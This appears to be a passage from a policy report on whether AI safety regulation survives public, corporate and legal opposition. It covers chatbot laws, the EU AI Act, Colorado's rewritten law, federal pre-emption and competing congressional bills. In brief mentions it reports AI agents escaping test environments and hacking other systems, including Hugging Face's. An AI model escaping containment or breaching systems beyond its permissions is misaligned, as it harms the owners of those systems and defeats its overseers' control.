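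Courts have been a greater threat to age limits than public opinion. France's top court struck down a ban for under-15s before it could take effect in January 2027, according to *French Top Court Gets It Right* (Collings, 2026), written for a digital rights group that opposed the ban. In Australia, Reddit and a libertarian group have challenged the country's social media ban in the High Court, where Reddit's lawyer argued that it restricts political debate (AsiaOne, *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*, 2026).

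### The chatbot laws of 2026

American legislators have mostly chosen to regulate what chatbots do, especially with children. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 bills on chatbots in 37 states this year. The bills cover matters such as telling users they are talking to a machine, checking ages, responding to signs of self-harm and limiting designs that keep people talking. The tracker has a category for bills that bar minors from chatbots but none for bills that bar adults.

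Rules that require chatbots to show a notice should provoke little public anger among adults, who can still use them. Companies have more to lose, and they can weaken a bill without openly opposing it. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write the rules to exempt some of their main products. Few voters would notice this countermobilisation, and a poll showing support for "chatbot safety" would not reveal which products had been exempted.

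Australia passed a broader law on 25 November 2026. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the Digital Duty of Care Act sets minimum safety standards for online services, including AI chatbots, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. The government had first proposed a maximum fine of A$109 million, but it needed votes from the Greens, a minor party that wanted tougher penalties. It also narrowed the law. According to The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026), it exempted small businesses and religious organisations, and dropped a power for ministers to define new kinds of online harm.

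The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law authoritarian and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador objected too. Both objected before any users had lost a service because of the law.

### Data centres

Residents who fight a data centre are usually angry that officials have allowed something rather than restricted it. The newsletter Gradient Flow calls the dispute one about legitimacy. Neighbours get noise, construction and perhaps higher electricity bills, while most of the benefits go to companies and users elsewhere. Some town officials had signed agreements that barred them from naming the developer. One township voted 4–1 against rezoning land for a data centre, then settled after the developer sued.

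A moratorium gives these residents what they want, but builders and local officials would have good reason to oppose it. A large project can employ roughly 500 construction workers for two to six years. In Mount Pleasant, a Wisconsin village of about 28,000 people, Microsoft was expected to owe about $19.6 million in property tax for 2026, or about $700 per resident.

AI users would notice a moratorium on data centres only later, if at all. Developers could build elsewhere, perhaps in places with weaker environmental rules. If they could not, computing power would become scarcer, and Gradient Flow expects large companies to outbid small businesses and individuals for the best models. Someone who campaigned against a data centre might then be annoyed when their chatbot became slower or more expensive. Opposition to data centres is therefore poor evidence that people would accept losing the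 services that run in them.

### Three restrictions compared

Suppose Congress requires a licence for any model more capable than those already on sale. In a second case, a large state bans apps that offer adults an AI friend or romantic partner. In a third, the federal government pauses frontier AI after finding a dangerous flaw and orders a company to withdraw a popular model that people rely on, while rival models stay available.

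The probabilities are rough judgements.

| Type of reaction | Prediction | Licence | Companion ban | Withdrawn model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Within a month, a poll finds more people against the restriction than for it | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Opinion | Within six months, support for the restriction falls at least 10 points, and it stays down for two years | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Countermobilisation | Within a month, at least 500,000 people sign a petition against it | 3% | 15% | 65% |
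| Countermobilisation | Within two years, AI companies spend at least $10 million on fighting it | 95% | 45% | 80% |
| Law | Within two years, opponents get it repealed, weakened or blocked in court | 30% | 65% | 60% |

The licence would have wealthy opponents, but it would anger few voters, because it fits what most Americans tell pollsters they want and wouldn't affect the chatbots they use now. This forecast about voters would be wrong if developers persuaded people that the licence was raising prices or letting China get ahead.

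The reaction to the companion ban is the hardest to predict, because most people do not have an AI partner and many dislike the idea, but some would still object to the state deciding how adults spend their free time. Users would probably evade the ban by moving to general chatbots or foreign apps, which would reduce the pressure to repeal it. The figure for a change in the law is high mainly because of the courts, where companies would argue that the ban restricts speech. The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech.

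Withdrawing the model would bring the fastest protest. GPT-4o's users organised within days, even though that model had a replacement. Public support could still last if the government explained the danger well, since most Americans say it should be able to block a risky system. The 60% chance of a change in the law reflects how hard it would be to keep a popular product off the market for months if no one could see the harm it might have done.

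### If people come to depend on AI

Growing dependence on AI would affect public opinion of the licence less than opinion of the other restrictions, because people would still have the models they rely on and might want stricter checks on any replacement. The licence's drawback would become visible if patients abroad could use a much better medical model that Americans could not. The chance of a majority opposing the licence might then rise from 10% to 20%.

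If more people used and came to depend on AI companions, more would be prepared to fight a ban, and the chance of a petition with 500,000 signatures might rise from 15% to 40%. But people without companions might see the same dependence as proof that the state should step in. Opinion could polarise, with little change in overall support for the ban.

The forecast for a withdrawn model would change most if many organisations depended on it. Italian programmers were back to normal within days because they could get round the block, and today's users could often switch to a rival. A hospital or payroll company that had built its systems around one model could not switch so quickly. Employers and public services would then join the protest, and they have far more influence than the users who wrote posts about GPT-4o. If many organisations were this dependent, there might be a 75% chance that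 more people would oppose the withdrawal than support it, and an 85% chance that opponents would get it weakened or ended.

A government could reduce that risk by giving notice, keeping a safer replacement ready and letting essential services switch last. These measures suit a planned retirement better than an emergency, because each week of notice prolongs the danger from a model that should be withdrawn immediately. For an emergency, the government would have to prepare before anyone knew which model was at fault.

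## Will AI safety regulation last?

Opponents can weaken or block an AI law without repealing it. They can postpone its start, cut its requirements, get a higher level of government to override it, or keep the responsible agency too small to enforce it. Voters would probably notice a repeal, but few people follow changes to a start date.

### Delay and dilution

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed postponing the rules by up to 16 months, and EU lawmakers have since delayed and slimmed down parts of the Act. There is no sign that the public wanted this. In a survey by Lundgren and Tallberg a month after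 the proposal, Germans strongly preferred regulation aimed at safety.

The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Far fewer companies had a reason to fight these rules, because they bind a small number of developers, while the high-risk rules affect employers, banks and manufacturers across Europe.

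Colorado's AI Act, also from 2024, deals with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Its history is unusually well documented, though the law does not deal with catastrophic accidents. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that almost as soon as Governor Jared Polis signed the act, he joined its main sponsor and the state's attorney general in promising to revise it, citing the technology industry's concerns. Legislators could not agree on changes in 2025, so they delayed its start from February to June 2026. Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* lists two members of Congress and Denver's mayor among those who pressed for the delay. Polis then appointed a task force, which met partly in private and had a format similar to one the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had proposed.

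In May 2026 the legislature passed a bill based on the task force's plan, by 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate. The bill requires companies to tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them, and lets people ask for a human review. But it removed the requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, as well as the duty of care to avoid discrimination, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group. The new version takes effect in January 2027, more than two and a half years after Polis signed the original.

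The federal government added to the pressure. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the original Act, and the Justice Department took its side. A judge suspended enforcement, but only because a rewrite was already under way and the attorney general had agreed. LexBlog points out that Colorado began trying to amend the law before President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, so the order cannot have started that effort.

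No pollster seems to have asked Coloradans about the Act itself. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, published a poll on a related question. *New Poll* (2026) found that 78% of likely voters wanted to stop companies from using personal data to set individual prices or wages, though nearly three-quarters had heard little or nothing about the practice. The legislature passed a bill against the practice, but Polis vetoed it (Vivek, *Summary of Legislation*, 2026). Legislators had not given up on regulating AI, since they also passed rules on children's use of chatbots and limits on AI therapy that year.

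In California, regulation was weakened before anything became law. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Meta, Google, several investors and some Democratic members of Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The AI Policy Institute had reported about 70% support among Californians, and the state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, 28%. Both organisations were parties to the dispute and worded their questions very differently, so neither figure is very reliable.

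A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require audits or a way to shut models down. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois has since passed one too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These weaker laws have so far survived in all three states.

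### Pre-emption

The industry's main argument for pre-emption is that a different set of rules in every state is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that federal pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Without faster adoption, the saving would be closer to $39 billion.

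| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order creating a task force to sue states and withholding some broadband money | The task force joined xAI's case, but Colorado rewrote its law before any ruling |
| June 2026 | A draft bill suspending some state laws for three years | Its core became the FRONTIER Act |
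| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat laws like Colorado's as partly pre-empted | The commission asked for public comment |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, barring new state duties on transparency about risks, audits and incident reports | Its Democratic sponsor revised it in November to let stronger state laws stand |
| September 2026 | A Senate draft that would also let the government block unsafe models | It has not become law |

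The attempts by the president and his agencies to displace state law have a legal weakness. The privacy group EPIC has argued each time that neither the president nor the trade commission has the authority to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these attempts was a statute. But a threat can work without legal authority if a state would rather change its law than go to court.

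The proposals in Congress traded state powers for federal safety rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes this trade in the September draft. The risk is that states could lose their powers before the federal safety rules are in place. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws at once, while the market of private auditors meant to replace them would take years to set up.

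Public opinion explains less of the defeat of the pre-emption moratorium than the 99–1 vote might suggest. Most Americans want AI safety rules, but many have no view on whether Washington or the states should take the lead. State officials had a much clearer interest, because the moratorium would have taken away their own powers. EPIC reports that 40 attorneys general and hundreds of legislators opposed it, an example of how organised opposition can protect safety laws as well as weaken them.

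### Weak enforcement

Several proposals would require a developer to pass an assessment before releasing a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a rule can be enforced only to the extent that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. An overstretched office would have to either delay new models, which would anger developers, or approve them without much checking.

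SB 53 has now reached the stage where implementation problems appear, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so a future attorney general could neglect to enforce it even if its text stayed the same.

The European Commission may soon test its new powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could not impose its large fines for this kind of accident.

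### The bills before Congress

By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House of Representatives, but none had reached a vote of the full House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The table compares the three main proposals on frontier AI with a draft that Anthropic has circulated privately. It relies mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and, for the Anthropic draft, on *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

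| Proposal | Who tests models | Power to block a model | Stronger state laws | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Yes, but the bill sets no binding safety standards | Stay in force | One Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Advanced models need approval before release | Stay in force | One Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Stay in force | Two Democrats and one Republican |
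| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators whom developers may pay | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Some lose force | Not introduced |

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The delay would give the government time to hire evaluators, but it would also let opponents seek changes before anyone has seen the law work in practice.

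Anthropic's thresholds resemble those in the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), where they help define the risks that developers must plan for. Anthropic's draft would use them as a test for blocking a model, which makes them much harder to meet because officials would have to show that the harm was imminent. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today, and could keep Congress from passing anything stronger later. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible, but after the criticism it said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

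### Who has done the weakening

So far, almost all the opposition to AI safety rules has come from companies, business groups and politicians. None of the cases above involved large numbers of ordinary people demanding weaker rules, and the polls that exist mostly show support for stronger ones. The Colorado Sun describes two years of intense debate in Colorado ending "with little fanfare", which suggests there was no popular revolt.

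The industry has not been united, however. OpenAI urged members of Congress in September to pass a safety law quickly, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a July statement asking the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A company may also welcome a law because it expects to shape it. In Colorado, a coalition of unions and consumer groups praised the weaker version as a good first step, so some of the public's usual defenders accepted the compromise.

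The public has had little reason so far to be angry about AI laws. Colorado's law never took effect, and the state laws on frontier AI require companies to produce documents without taking anything away from users. Organised interests have shown that they can weaken an AI law without help from voters, but it is still unclear how voters would respond to a law that took something away from them.

### When the public could become the main threat

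Backlash is most likely to start when people lose something they notice, for example if an emergency order took away a model they already used. If the order prevented an accident, many users would conclude that the danger had been invented. The danger would also be harder for them to imagine than a car crash was for drivers when the seat-belt interlock kept their cars from starting.

If AI regulation became identified with one party, that irritation would affect how people vote. The first FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led it, has not formally joined the revised version. The revised bill's strength alone does not explain this, because the SAFE AI Act is stronger and has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. If Democrats passed a law without Republican votes, Republican voters might come to oppose it, even though most of them now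 want more regulation. The law would then be at risk every time control of Congress changed.

Contested moral provisions are a different kind of danger, because they could turn people against a safety law that had cost them nothing.

### An AI welfare clause in a safety bill

No legislature is known to have combined AI safety rules with protections for the models themselves, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a frontier safety bill requires licences and incident reports. Its sponsors then add a clause that requires developers to check whether their models might be able to suffer, and to keep a copy of any model they retire.

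The AI welfare clause would shift debate over the bill from regulation, its most popular subject, to welfare, its least popular. A company that disliked the licences could pay for advertisements against "the robot rights bill" without mentioning licences. Far more Americans want AI regulation than support welfare standards for AI, and few think any existing system can feel.

They could then force a vote on an amendment stating that AI systems are not persons. Few legislators would want to vote no after Oklahoma's House passed such a bill almost unanimously. If the amendment passed, courts would have to reconcile it with the welfare clause. If it failed, the legislators who voted against it would face advertisements about their vote at the next election.

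The clause could also divide the bill's supporters. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and many other organisations asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards. One was the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that has also published criticism of AI personhood. Maloy represents Utah, which has denied AI systems personhood since 2024. Some safety researchers might object too, because thieves could steal a stored copy of a dangerous model.

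If the bill passed anyway, a lawsuit on behalf of a retired model could give opponents another chance to attack it. Congress could remove only the clause that caused the anger, but legislators who reopen a law often change other parts too. The 1974 law that banned the seat-belt interlock also made air-bag rules harder to adopt.

As a rough judgement, there is a 60% chance that Congress would remove or gut such a clause within four years of passing it, and a 15% chance that it would weaken the incident reporting requirements in the same law. The risk is probably greater before the vote, when the clause could drive away the few Republicans the bill needed to pass.

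Opponents of AI rights could use the same method by attaching a ban on AI personhood to a popular safety bill. The ban would attract conservative votes, and later legislators could not easily repeal it without appearing to attack the safety rules.

### A law written after an accident

Incidents already drive AI legislation. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Days later, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Framework by Settra's *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lieu, one of the sponsors, cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed way to shut AI systems down. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress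 on any subject.

A law passed this quickly could be too focused on the last accident to prevent the next one. It could also be stricter than people would accept once they had stopped worrying. But earlier laws of this kind suggest that companies would object before the public did. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002 with only three votes against. The Act is still in force, but in 2010 Congress exempted smaller companies from one of its most expensive auditing rules. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear fuel soon after the first atomic bombs, then relaxed the law in 1954 to encourage private nuclear power.

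The same article describes a slower response to a frightening technology. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, threatened to ban research that combined DNA from different organisms. A local review board held public meetings twice a week that autumn, at which Harvard and MIT scientists explained their experiments. In February 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than the federal ones, and Cambridge went on to become a centre of the biotechnology industry. This is a single favourable example, and no accident had happened in Cambridge. A government that has just lost a hospital network to an AI system may not have the eight months that Cambridge took to adopt its rules.

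Congress could pass a narrow emergency power right away and leave the permanent rules for later. But once the emergency is over, it might never return to them.

### Designing a law to last

The legislative record gives some support for putting contested subjects in separate statutes. The draft Great American AI Act covered the workforce, education and research as well as frontier safety. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Its frontier safety provisions then became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with sponsors from both parties. But separate bills give sponsors less to bargain with and compete for time in Congress, and an unpopular provision such as AI welfare would probably fail by itself.

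A review date can help or hurt, depending on what it applies to. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an expiry date that would have returned powers to the states. By July that date was gone, and ARI complained that the FRONTIER Act would restrict states permanently. A review date on safety rules instead helps their opponents, by giving them a scheduled chance at repeal. Colorado had no formal review date, but its repeated delays had a similar effect, and businesses were better prepared for each new round than the public. AI changes so quickly that some review is probably unavoidable, but a review date is safer than an expiry date.

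Incident reports can show people a benefit of regulation they would otherwise never see. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act's definition of a serious incident did not require anyone to have suffered harm, unlike the definitions in the California and New York laws. Under that definition, regulators could publish near misses, the closest thing AI safety has to a list of lives saved. But companies may under-report if each report brings bad publicity, and some details would help attackers. A run of alarming reports could also lead to a rushed law, and regulators would be tempted to exaggerate the accidents they had prevented.

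A new majority is less likely to treat a law as the other side's project if both parties sponsored it. But sponsors from the other party usually want something in return, often weaker rules. Bipartisan support also doesn't guarantee agreement on safety, since the votes that diluted Colorado's law were strongly bipartisan.

None of these choices gives anyone a financial reason to defend the law. Independent auditors might have one, because their income would depend on the law. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would create an auditing industry, whereas the SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators, who are more independent of developers but cannot campaign for their own budget. Some auditors may be in business before Congress votes, since the White House has told frontier developers to hire external auditors by 31 December. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors may defend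 a law whose audits are easy to pass.
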